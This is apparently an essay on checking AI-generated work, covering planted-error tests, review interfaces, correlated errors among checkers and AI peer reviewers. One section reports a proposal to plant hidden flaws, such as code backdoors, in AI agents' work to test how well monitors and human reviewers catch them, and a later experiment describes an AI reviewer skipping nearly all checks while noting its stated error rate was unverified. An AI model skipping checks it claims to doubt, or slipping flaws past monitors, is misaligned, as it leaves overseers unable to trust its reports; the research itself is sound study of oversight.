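Chen and Howe tried spreading the planted targets evenly instead, and compared this with using a second reader. They based the comparison on breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read every image and a third settles disagreements. If only one person reads each image, the time saved can be used to read planted ones. Volunteers, mostly undergraduates, searched for a letter T in visual noise in the first experiment and for fuzzy discs resembling tumours in the second. Without planted images, 4% of images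 contained a target. Adding them raised this to 44%, which works out at about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones. The volunteers knew about the planted images and got feedback on them.

In both experiments, the odds were about nine to one that people found more of the real targets with planting than with two readers. But false alarms nearly tripled in the second experiment, to about 20%. The first experiment gave weak evidence of better sensitivity and the second gave none, and Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. Planting could still help an organisation that mainly wants fewer misses, but somebody would have to deal with the extra objections.

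The threshold formula gives a rough estimate of how a more modest program would affect the reviewer who catches 70% of errors and raises false alarms on 1% of correct outputs when 1% of outputs are wrong. If the firm adds one planted error for every 20 real outputs, 5.7% of what she reads will be wrong. If she adjusts her threshold to match, her catch rate will rise to 88% and her false alarm rate to 4.5%. Over 10,000 real outputs, she will catch about 18 more errors and raise about 345 more false alarms, or nearly 20 for each extra error caught.

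This is worthwhile only if a missed error does the firm at least 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. In Lijo's example, a missed error takes 600 minutes to sort out, so a false alarm would have to take less than about 30 minutes, before counting the time spent on the planted drafts. Planting therefore makes most sense where reviewers object too rarely for the firm, for instance because somebody else suffers the consequences of a miss. If their threshold for objecting is already right for the firm, lowering it makes things worse.

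A catch rate measured with planted errors applies only while the planting continues. If a firm plants errors for three months, gets a reassuring result and stops, its reviewers may go back to missing more errors.

### Planted errors in AI work

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested how well experts notice mistakes by an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each from one to five on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points. They later excluded eight of these, because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required outside knowledge. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but did not know about the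 planted errors.

The experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores. Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts noticed 29% of scores that were wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four. They were also better at noticing when the AI was too generous (51%) than when it was too harsh (40%). The overall catch rate is low considering that more than a quarter of the scores were planted errors, far more than a reviewer of good AI drafts would see. But the scores are partly matters of opinion, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's answers, so factual errors might be easier to catch.

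The experts changed their own scores only 17% of the time when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that people often notice a bad AI output without acting on it. I think the result is less worrying, because the experts had already given their own scores, so anyone who disagreed with the AI could leave theirs alone. Only about a sixth of the changes they made where an error had been planted moved their scores towards the wrong one.

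In most AI review, the AI writes a draft that goes out unless the reviewer changes it, so an error she notices but doesn't correct still reaches the client. A firm that plants errors should therefore check whether the reviewer corrected them in the version she approved, as well as whether she flagged them.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (November 2026) propose in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI companies disclose results of this kind, either publicly or to the government. Their proposal concerns AI agents that do research inside the companies, where other AI systems monitor most of the work and people review very little. Each company would plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and report the share that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers identified. They point out that US regulators already require similar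 tests of airport screeners and of clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results.

Placing the flaws throughout the agents' work matters because people see so little of it. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. A test that gave flawed transcripts directly to those reviewers could show an excellent catch rate even if the review process as a whole missed nearly everything that goes wrong. Apollo Research has already planted flaws to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues, who work there, report that no company has yet published such a test of its human reviewers.

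To fill that gap, companies would need to report separate catch rates for their monitors and their human reviewers, not a single combined figure. If the monitors catch 95% of flaws and people catch none of the rest, 5% get through. The same share gets through if the monitors catch 80% and people catch three-quarters of the rest. Both companies would publish the same combined figure, even though the first has no working human review. Companies would also need to report false alarm rates, since a monitor could catch every flaw by flagging every output.

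### When staff recognize or resent the tests

Houston's analysts recognized 31 of 284 made-up drug cases (11%) and 13 of 381 in toxicology (3%). Some forms looked suspicious because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, so Quality Division staff started writing with their non-dominant hand. Two analysts who sat near each other noticed that their samples gave almost identical readings. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

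Reviewers can sometimes recognize a planted error in an AI draft as a test. Someone who changes a revenue figure may forget to change the growth rate calculated from it, or may write "$4.20m" in a document that otherwise says "$4.2 million". A reviewer will soon learn to look for such slips. Recognition at Houston's rate wouldn't distort the results much. If a reviewer recognizes 10% of planted errors as tests and catches 70% of the others, her measured catch rate is 73%. Recognition becomes a serious problem when it is common, or when nobody knows how common it is.

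Houston therefore gives a Starbucks gift card to analysts who correctly identify a made-up case. They have to explain what gave it away, which helps the Quality Division make the next one better. A wrong guess costs a dollar. The rewards made analysts unusually alert to the program, which may have improved their work on real cases too, or may only have led them to look for signs of a made-up case, such as neat handwriting.

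The gift cards also make the tests feel less like a trap. Hundl and colleagues say that winning the support of staff and outside partners is one of the hardest parts of keeping the program going. The laboratory introduced it gradually over several years, and analysts can cite their results when they testify in court. Houston spent about $29,000 on toxicology supplies in 2018 and very little on supplies for the other sections, but Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to run the program. Changing a number in a draft is much quicker than preparing a blood sample, so a firm checking AI outputs should need less staff time.

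Staff have more reason to object if their employer uses the results against them individually. Under EU rules, many airports take screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate off the job until they have had more training and passed a test. That is reasonable when a screener has seen hundreds of projected weapons, but it would be unfair to a reviewer who has seen only 20 planted errors. A reviewer who normally catches 75% of errors has about a one in ten chance of catching 12 or fewer of those 20. In a team of ten equally good reviewers, one would probably look much worse than the rest by chance.

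## Designing the review step

A firm that wants AI drafts checked has to decide what the reviewer sees, in what order, and what she must do before approving a draft. Researchers have compared many of these choices, though in experiments with far more errors than a good AI system makes.

### What the reviewer sees

Some review tools show an AI's opinion of a draft next to the draft. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of such an opinion help. They gave paid online raters single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, and asked whether each was accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web for each sentence, picked quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict with a confidence level. One group saw none of this, and nine others saw different parts of it.

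The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure, and its verdict was right for only 60.5% of them. Some raters saw the assistant's search results and quotations but not its verdict. They did better than unassisted raters when the verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and about the same when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored about 85% when the assistant was right, a larger gain. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, and overall they were not reliably better. Their accuracy when the assistant was wrong must have fallen by about 20 points for the two effects to cancel out. Showing the verdict alone did no statistically significant harm, but showing it with the reasoning or a confidence level clearly did, even though the screen warned raters in several places that the material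 could mislead them.

In a later round, raters from the same pool had become better at the task with practice, and showing them quotations as evidence no longer improved their accuracy. The full display, with verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than unassisted raters. A firm whose reviewers do the same work every day should expect results closer to those of the later round.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) also found that AI suggestions helped mainly when they were right. People answered difficult questions after seeing an AI model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

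Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on error detection more directly. They had 162 people check AI answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by an AI model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates in the paper.

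| What people could see | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Catch rate | False alarms, as a share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a firm that measured only accuracy and speed would choose the AI explanation. That would be a bad choice if missed errors do serious harm, because people who saw the explanation missed about 60% of the wrong answers. Accuracy would be an even worse guide if errors were rare. At an error rate of 1%, with the same catch rates and false alarm rates, the explanation group would judge about 97% of answers correctly and the full-article group about 91%. The explanation group would still let through more than twice as many errors.

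In signal detection terms, all three groups had roughly the same sensitivity. The explanation mainly raised people's threshold for objecting, as the rarity of errors also does. A reviewer who seldom sees an error and also sees an AI endorse each draft has two reasons to let drafts pass.

Participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify it. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. The experiment therefore shows how a persuasive explanation affects a reviewer, and a second checker that looked for errors might do better.

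Evidence can also convince reviewers that a wrong answer is right. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, cites a study in which experts over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. The safest default is to link each claim to its source passage and leave out the AI's argument for the claim.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

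People who see a suggested answer first tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) applies the idea to decisions made with AI, where the AI's answer is the anchor and keeps people from considering alternatives. One remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, features that make people think before they accept a recommendation. Their analysis covers 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some participants answered first and could then revise their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion or had to click a button to see it.

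When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given a forcing function and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore had a large effect, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. Over all questions, forcing made no difference (57% against 56%). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait.

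Answering before seeing the AI's answer may still protect people from adopting its mistakes, as the experts' scores in *EduPanel* suggested. But that experiment had no group that saw the AI's score first, so something other than the order may explain the result.

The time a reviewer needs to work out her own answer before seeing the AI's depends on the question. Writing her own version of a ten-page brief would defeat the purpose of using AI. A single fact takes much less time, because she has to look it up anyway. She can copy the revenue figure from the company's filing before she opens the draft, instead of reading the draft's figure and then searching the filing for a match. Similarly, a doctor can list the main points of a consultation before reading the AI's note, which should make a missing allergy easier to notice. A firm could require reviewers to answer first for the few items where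 a mistake would do the most harm.

### Pauses and questions

Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar split for part of their task. Forcing functions helped both groups spot the right ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong, but only people who enjoy effortful thinking got significantly better at choosing the best replacement.

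People performed best on cases the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. A firm that chooses its review screen based on staff preference may therefore choose one that lets more errors through.

Another kind of forcing function is a question the reviewer must answer about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people, who each reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final judgment, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan. Others had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions and a fourth answered neither.

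People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. Since neither group differed reliably from people who were asked no question, the experiment doesn't support the paper's headline claim that asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance.

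A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It found that people who answered the assumptions question had lower odds of judging the work correctly than people who answered no questions. But it also found that people did better on the tasks with planted errors, while the simple averages show that they did worse. The team may have accidentally swapped correct and incorrect judgments in the adjusted model. Until this is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence for or against asking questions.

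Separate interviews with twelve people suggest that questions might help by sending reviewers back to the source. While answering, participants often went back to material they had barely looked at before. A question that the reviewer can answer only by opening the source, such as which page a figure appears on, might have this effect more reliably. The answer would also show whether she had opened it.

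### Checking claim by claim

A reviewer can read a draft from start to finish or compare each claim with its source. None of these experiments compared the two methods directly, but some indicate where checking each claim is likely to work.

A short extract works well for checking brief, self-contained facts. When Irons and colleagues asked people to check a simple answer, such as the location of a study, the kind of supporting material made no significant difference to accuracy. For answers that listed or summarised several things, people given the full article were more accurate than people given the AI explanation, and somewhat more accurate than people given three paragraphs, although the second difference could be chance. A short extract may leave out the information that would show a summary is incomplete.

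Splitting a task into parts can also leave out what the task was meant to find out. Xu and colleagues had an AI model divide each question into about nine smaller ones, answer those it was confident about and pass the rest to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required a web search, but fell by 42 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The whole comparison used only 122 questions, so each of these figures is based on few of them. Accuracy didn't change on judging whether an AI was being deceptive in a conversation. The model had written smaller questions about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, so nobody had to answer the question about deception.

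Omissions pose the same problem in ordinary work, because a list of a document's claims doesn't include what the document leaves out. Reviewers who check claim by claim therefore need to at least check the whole document against the source for anything it should include but doesn't.

False alarms also add up when a reviewer checks every sentence. The medical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied had about 29 sentences each, so checking one note at 33 seconds per sentence would take 16 minutes. A reviewer with the same catch rate and false alarm rate as the people who saw three paragraphs would find an invented statement in about one note in three, and would wrongly object to four or five sentences in every note. She would probably object less often once she learned how rare errors were, but even a tenth of that false alarm rate would produce more false alarms than real catches. It makes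 more sense to check only the claims that could do serious harm if wrong, such as doses, amounts and deadlines.

### Reviewing an agent's record

An AI agent that browses websites for half an hour leaves a long record of actions, explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such records, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent can operate a web browser.

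In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. The record included this step, but only three participants noticed.

The second study compared ways of summarising a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People also took longest with the list. Those who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong price.

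For the third study, the team built an interface around the list and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each reviewed four runs with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the results were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

The reported averages imply that this small gain of two correct judgments came from marking fewer correct results as wrong, since people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface. With the new interface, people took 230 seconds to catch an error instead of 271, but when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

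The study had so few participants that the new interface could be considerably better or worse than these results suggest. The researchers also prepared its links and highlights by hand, and an automatic version might make mistakes. But the rise in misplaced confidence has a plausible cause, because the interface put a green tick next to any requirement that the agent's record wrongly listed as met, which showed reviewers the system's positive assessment of its own work, as the AI explanations had.

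Participants particularly liked seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find. A firm can ask for both at the top of any agent's report without building a new interface. A note such as "Youth price not found, estimated" would have shown an aquarium visitor where the error was. The agent can't list assumptions it didn't record, so somebody still has to check some runs in full.

### If errors were rare

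Errors were common in all of these experiments. The AI was wrong 25% of the time in the meal experiment, about 40% of the time on the sentences that Jain and colleagues analysed most closely, and 50% of the time in the last study of agent records. Three of the five writing tasks contained errors. The results may not carry over to a reviewer who sees an error only every few days.

A forcing function also takes more time per additional error caught when errors are rare. A 30-second wait before each of 10,000 outputs takes 83 hours in total. Suppose it raises the catch rate from 8% to 27%, as forcing did with the meals. If a quarter of the outputs are wrong, reviewers catch 475 more errors, which works out to about ten minutes of waiting for each, but if only 1% are wrong, they catch 19 more, at over four hours each.

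That could still be worthwhile in Lijo's example, where a missed error takes ten hours to sort out. But it assumes the wait works as well after thousands of correct outputs, when the reviewer may have started reading email during it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A firm with risk tiers could start with the highest tier.

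### Workload and signs of rubber-stamping

A good review screen won't help a reviewer who has too little time to use it. In the last study of agent records, people spent nearly four minutes on each run and caught about half of the wrong results. At that pace, 100 runs would take more than six hours. A firm should therefore set the time for each kind of check first, then use it to calculate the daily quota.

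These experiments offer little guidance on how long a session should be. People spent about 15 minutes on the meals and 17 minutes checking answers about the articles, and neither experiment compared short sessions with long ones. A firm that plants errors can test this by placing them at random through the day and comparing the share caught early in a session with the share caught late.

When errors are rare, approval rates are a poor way to detect rubber-stamping, or approval without a real check, though managers often use them for this. The reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 70% of errors at a 1% error rate and raises false alarms on 1% of correct outputs, approves 98.3% of what she reads. If her catch rate fell to 10%, she would approve 98.9%. Over 400 drafts, her objections would fall from about seven to four or five, a difference that could easily be chance.

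A long run without objections is more informative. The careful reviewer has an 18% chance of approving 100 drafts in a row, but only about a 0.1% chance of approving 400. A reviewer who hasn't objected to anything in ten working days is therefore worth a closer look, unless the AI system has become much more accurate or she has stopped raising false alarms. A target for objections would undermine this check, because somebody who objected to 1.7% of drafts at random would have the same approval rate as the careful reviewer but would catch only 1.7% of the errors.

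Time per item can prove that a check didn't happen, because nobody can compare a ten-page brief with its sources in 20 seconds, but it can't prove that a check was done well. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues timed people using the ordinary interface, those who accepted a wrong result spent 252 seconds on it, while those who caught the error spent 271. Many participants carefully checked the arithmetic, or compared the text with the screenshots, but missed a mistake somewhere else.

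Software can also record whether the reviewer opened the source. Opening it is necessary for a real check but doesn't guarantee one. Irons and colleagues excluded articles that participants finished in under 30 seconds or for which they had hardly used the supporting material. Even after this screening, people who saw AI explanations missed most of the wrong answers.

More detailed records of behaviour may be more useful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who used a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Participants who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, skipped understanding the task and searched only roughly for the relevant passage. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway. Such signs can help a firm decide whose work to audit first, but they don't show how many errors a reviewer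 misses. Collecting them also requires close monitoring of staff, who will soon learn to appear careful by opening every source and scrolling to the end.

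## Adding a second checker, human or machine

A firm whose reviewer catches 70% of errors can have another person, or an AI system, check the same outputs. If the second checker also catches 70%, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses, only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of errors get past both. For the firm with 100 wrong outputs a year, that would cut missed errors from 30 to nine.

In practice, checkers tend to miss the same errors. If each misses a share m of them, the share that both miss is

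m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. At a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% of errors get past both, so the second checker finds only ten or eleven of the 30 errors that the first one missed.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each catches 70% | Both miss, if each catches 95% |
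|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 30% | 5% |

Correlation between checkers increases the number of missed errors by a larger factor when the checkers are good. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 roughly doubles the errors that get past the weaker pair but multiplies those that get past the stronger pair by ten.

A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker objects to 1% of correct outputs and the firm acts on every objection, the 9,900 correct outputs produce up to 198 false alarms instead of 99.

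### Why checkers miss the same errors

One reason checkers miss the same errors is that they lack the same evidence. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small AI models from different companies on factual claims, some of which contained a wrong number or name. When the models saw only the claim, their misses had a correlation of about 0.4. For one kind of error, all three accepted the same false claim three times as often as they would have if their misses were independent, and for the other kind, 18 times as often. When they also received a trusted reference text, they never all accepted a false claim. This was a best case, because a real checker has to find the right source first. But it suggests that a second reviewer who opens the source will catch many more errors than one who only rereads the draft.

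AI models from the same family also make similar mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. The correlation between their errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so switching to another family helps more than changing the prompt. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model that grades another's answers tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, especially when both models come from the same provider. A firm should therefore review AI drafts with a model from a different provider.

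Changing the provider only partly solves the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this formula, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21, which makes ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that errors stayed correlated across two different kinds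 of AI judge, and when each vendor's more advanced models were used.

In Kohli's experiment, the best single model roughly matched or beat the majority vote of all nine, so unanimous approval by several models is weaker evidence than it looks. A second checker can still be useful, because a firm looking for errors can investigate any objection instead of taking a vote.

### A second person

Checkers may also put in less effort when they know somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested whether two people are less prone to automation bias than one, and Skitka's NASA report gives the details. The experiment used the same simulated cockpit and imperfect aid as before. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and made all the responses, while the other helped watch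 the display and did multiplication problems.

On average, participants missed 31% of the events the aid failed to announce and followed 54% of its wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If the two members of a pair had watched independently, they should have missed only about 10% of the unannounced events, and a difference that large would have been easy to detect with 48 pairs. Showing the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions didn't help either. Training participants about both kinds of error reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unannounced events.

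The second student had other work to do, shared a screen with the first and had no separate result to report. Many office sign-offs have the same weaknesses. In one case, five lawyers signed a brief that none of them had checked.

Separate checks work better. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched 320 blurred images, imitating breast X-rays, for a rare letter. In the first experiment, some worked alone and others believed they were one of two inspectors who couldn't see each other's results. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71% between them. The individual results imply a correlation of only about 0.07 between the two inspectors' misses. Pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, although these were very rare.

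In Cymek's second experiment, the second inspector could see marks that appeared to come from the first. The marks were scripted, and showed every target until the last quarter of the session, when they showed none. Second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors. Yet when the marks stopped, they found roughly a third of the targets, about as many as people working alone.

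Cymek cites less reassuring results from other tasks. In an experiment on checking documents, the closest of these to office review, people who followed a highly reliable first checker spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable one did not. In another experiment, second inspectors with several jobs to do checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's results. A busy second reviewer who trusts her colleague is therefore probably at greater risk than Cymek's volunteers were.

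Many European breast screening programmes have two people read each X-ray, so they offer evidence from real work. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screenings in which neither reader saw the other's result. The first reader recalled 2,928 women for further tests, which found 616 cancers. The second reader recalled another 612 women, whose tests found 82 more. The second reading raised the number of cancers found by 13% and produced about six and a half false alarms for each additional cancer.

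In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used records of 1.1 million women in England to examine whether the second reader should see the first reader's decision. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader passed the X-ray, the second recalled 2.3% of women whether or not they could see the decision. This suggests that seeing the first reader's decision influenced the second reader only when that decision was to recall.

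In England, where an arbitrator or panel settles disagreements, hiding the first reader's decision from the second had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. In an earlier Dutch study of a programme without arbitration, cited by Cooper and colleagues, screening found 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first decision and 76% when they could, but hiding the decision also led to more unnecessary biopsies. Neither study assigned readers at random. In England, even the first readers recalled fewer women at centres that hid their decisions, so some of the difference must come from the centres themselves.

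Hiding the first reviewer's comments on an AI draft takes little effort, because the second reviewer can open a clean copy. The firm can then compare what the two found and estimate how many errors both missed, as with Anna and Ben.

### Fixed checks and a model's judgment

Some machine checks follow a fixed rule. A program can look up whether a citation exists, add up a column of figures or run a set of software tests. It applies the same rule to every output, however well written it is. However, a fixed check finds only the errors it was designed to find. A person or a language model has to judge whether a cited case supports an argument or whether a summary omits something important.

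A combined system can have a model choose the claims and a program check them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested their own combined system, Skepthical, and eleven other AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Skepthical always retrieves the papers behind the claims it checks, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never retrieved a paper despite having access to the same online archive. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 47% of the planted citation errors and Claude Code caught 27%, even with detailed instructions. Machine learning showed no such gap, apparently because the models had learned more of that literature in training.

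Claude Code did check numbers by writing and running short programs, and in astrophysics it caught 91% of the planted numerical errors, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. An AI reviewer may use one optional tool and ignore another, so a firm should make the important checks compulsory.

The weak point in the combined system was choosing what to check. Skepthical missed numerical errors in its dedicated section mainly because it had never selected the statements to check. A firm can avoid this problem when it can list the items in advance. For example, it can look up every citation in a brief instead of letting a model pick the suspicious ones.

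### Planted errors in scientific papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven AI systems or settings review them. The best, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. All eleven together caught 93, and the general-purpose models alone caught a combined 91, but running the same model again added nothing.

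Pooling the eleven systems' results added 22 errors to the best system's total, so Litvak's conclusion that different models are surprisingly uncorrelated in what they catch holds for many errors. But all eleven missed seven of the 100 errors, which would almost certainly not have happened if their misses were independent. Those seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure and every exclusion. An extra model is unlikely to help with errors of that kind.

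The benchmark didn't measure false alarms, and pooling the systems' comments could produce a lot of them. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and all eleven together made 3,641, or about 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates and some must concern real flaws in the original papers, but someone would have to sort through them.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms. They ran their twelve systems on unaltered copies of the papers and had other AI models and programs judge the flags. For most systems, fewer than 10% of flags were clearly false. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 astrophysics papers, and only three were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, and 30% were false in the astrophysics papers and 67% in the machine learning papers.

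These percentages would probably be higher for good AI drafts, which contain fewer real mistakes to flag than published papers do.

The study also measured how much the systems' catches overlapped in astrophysics. Skepthical caught 71% of all planted errors and Claude Code caught 61%, and the correlation between their catches was 0.27. Together they would therefore miss about 17%, compared with 29% for Skepthical alone. On citation errors the correlation was only 0.04, but the two would still miss about 40% because neither was good at finding those errors. Low correlation helps only if the second checker also catches a reasonable share of errors by itself.

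### When the AI reviewer decides how much to check

In an experiment with 540 sessions, Lijo tested how an AI reviewer decides how much to check. The drafts resembled the two analysts' brief and gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter ending in June 2026. Some drafts had no planted error, and the rest had one, such as a figure from an earlier period or a figure with two digits swapped. The companies filed their accounts after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewer couldn't rely on memory.

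The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When the reviewer could choose the number and its instructions gave the true error rate, it nearly always made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. It checked everything in just over half of reviews at 5%, and in all of them at 10% and above.

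Lijo then had it review 40 drafts, 30% of which were wrong, under two sets of instructions. When told the true error rate, it let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, and none at all in 29 of the 40 reviews. It missed nine of the 12 errors, leaving wrong figures in 22.5% of the briefs. By the time values in its instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

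Warning the model to treat the stated record as unverified did not reliably help. Errors still got through in 17.5% of briefs, and the number of lookups hardly changed. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but checked nothing.

The AI reviewer failed by skipping checks, whereas the students in Skitka's cockpit study followed the aid against gauges they could see. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Skipping the check was sensible given the false information it had, because a 3% error rate is below the 4.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile. A sentence such as "this system is 97% accurate", copied from a vendor's brochure into the instructions, could therefore make the reviewer skip most of its checks. Removing the sentence and requiring all nine lookups is safer than adding a warning. Lijo cites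 a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the catch rate but warning about it did not.

More review can also be a waste. In a separate test, the reviewer received 20 drafts by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, with no information about that model's accuracy. It checked every line and corrected nothing, because the drafts contained no errors. This arrangement cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

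The experiment tested only one reviewing model on one kind of brief, and the model's instructions stated the costs. It also had too few wrong drafts at low error rates to show whether AI reviewers, like people, miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### Replacing people or keeping them

There is a strong case for letting machines do most of the inspection where a mistake costs little. Suppose that 1% of drafts are wrong and an AI reviewer catches 70% of the errors, about the share that the best systems caught in the planted-error tests. The error rate falls to 0.3%. In Lijo's earlier example, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 0.85%, so it isn't worth having a person read the remaining drafts. GPT-5.5 reviewed each of Litvak's papers for about 30 cents, far less than the cost of a person's time. Software companies already use AI to review code in a similar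 way.

The answer changes when mistakes are more serious. If an escaped error wastes 100 hours, the break-even error rate is 0.083%. A person should then spend about six minutes on each draft that the AI reviewer has passed, compared with 12 minutes without an AI reviewer. Six minutes may be too short, because the remaining errors are the ones the AI reviewer missed, and a person may also find them hard to spot. None of these studies measured how often people and models miss the same errors. Litvak didn't test whether human reviewers would have noticed the seven omissions that every system missed.

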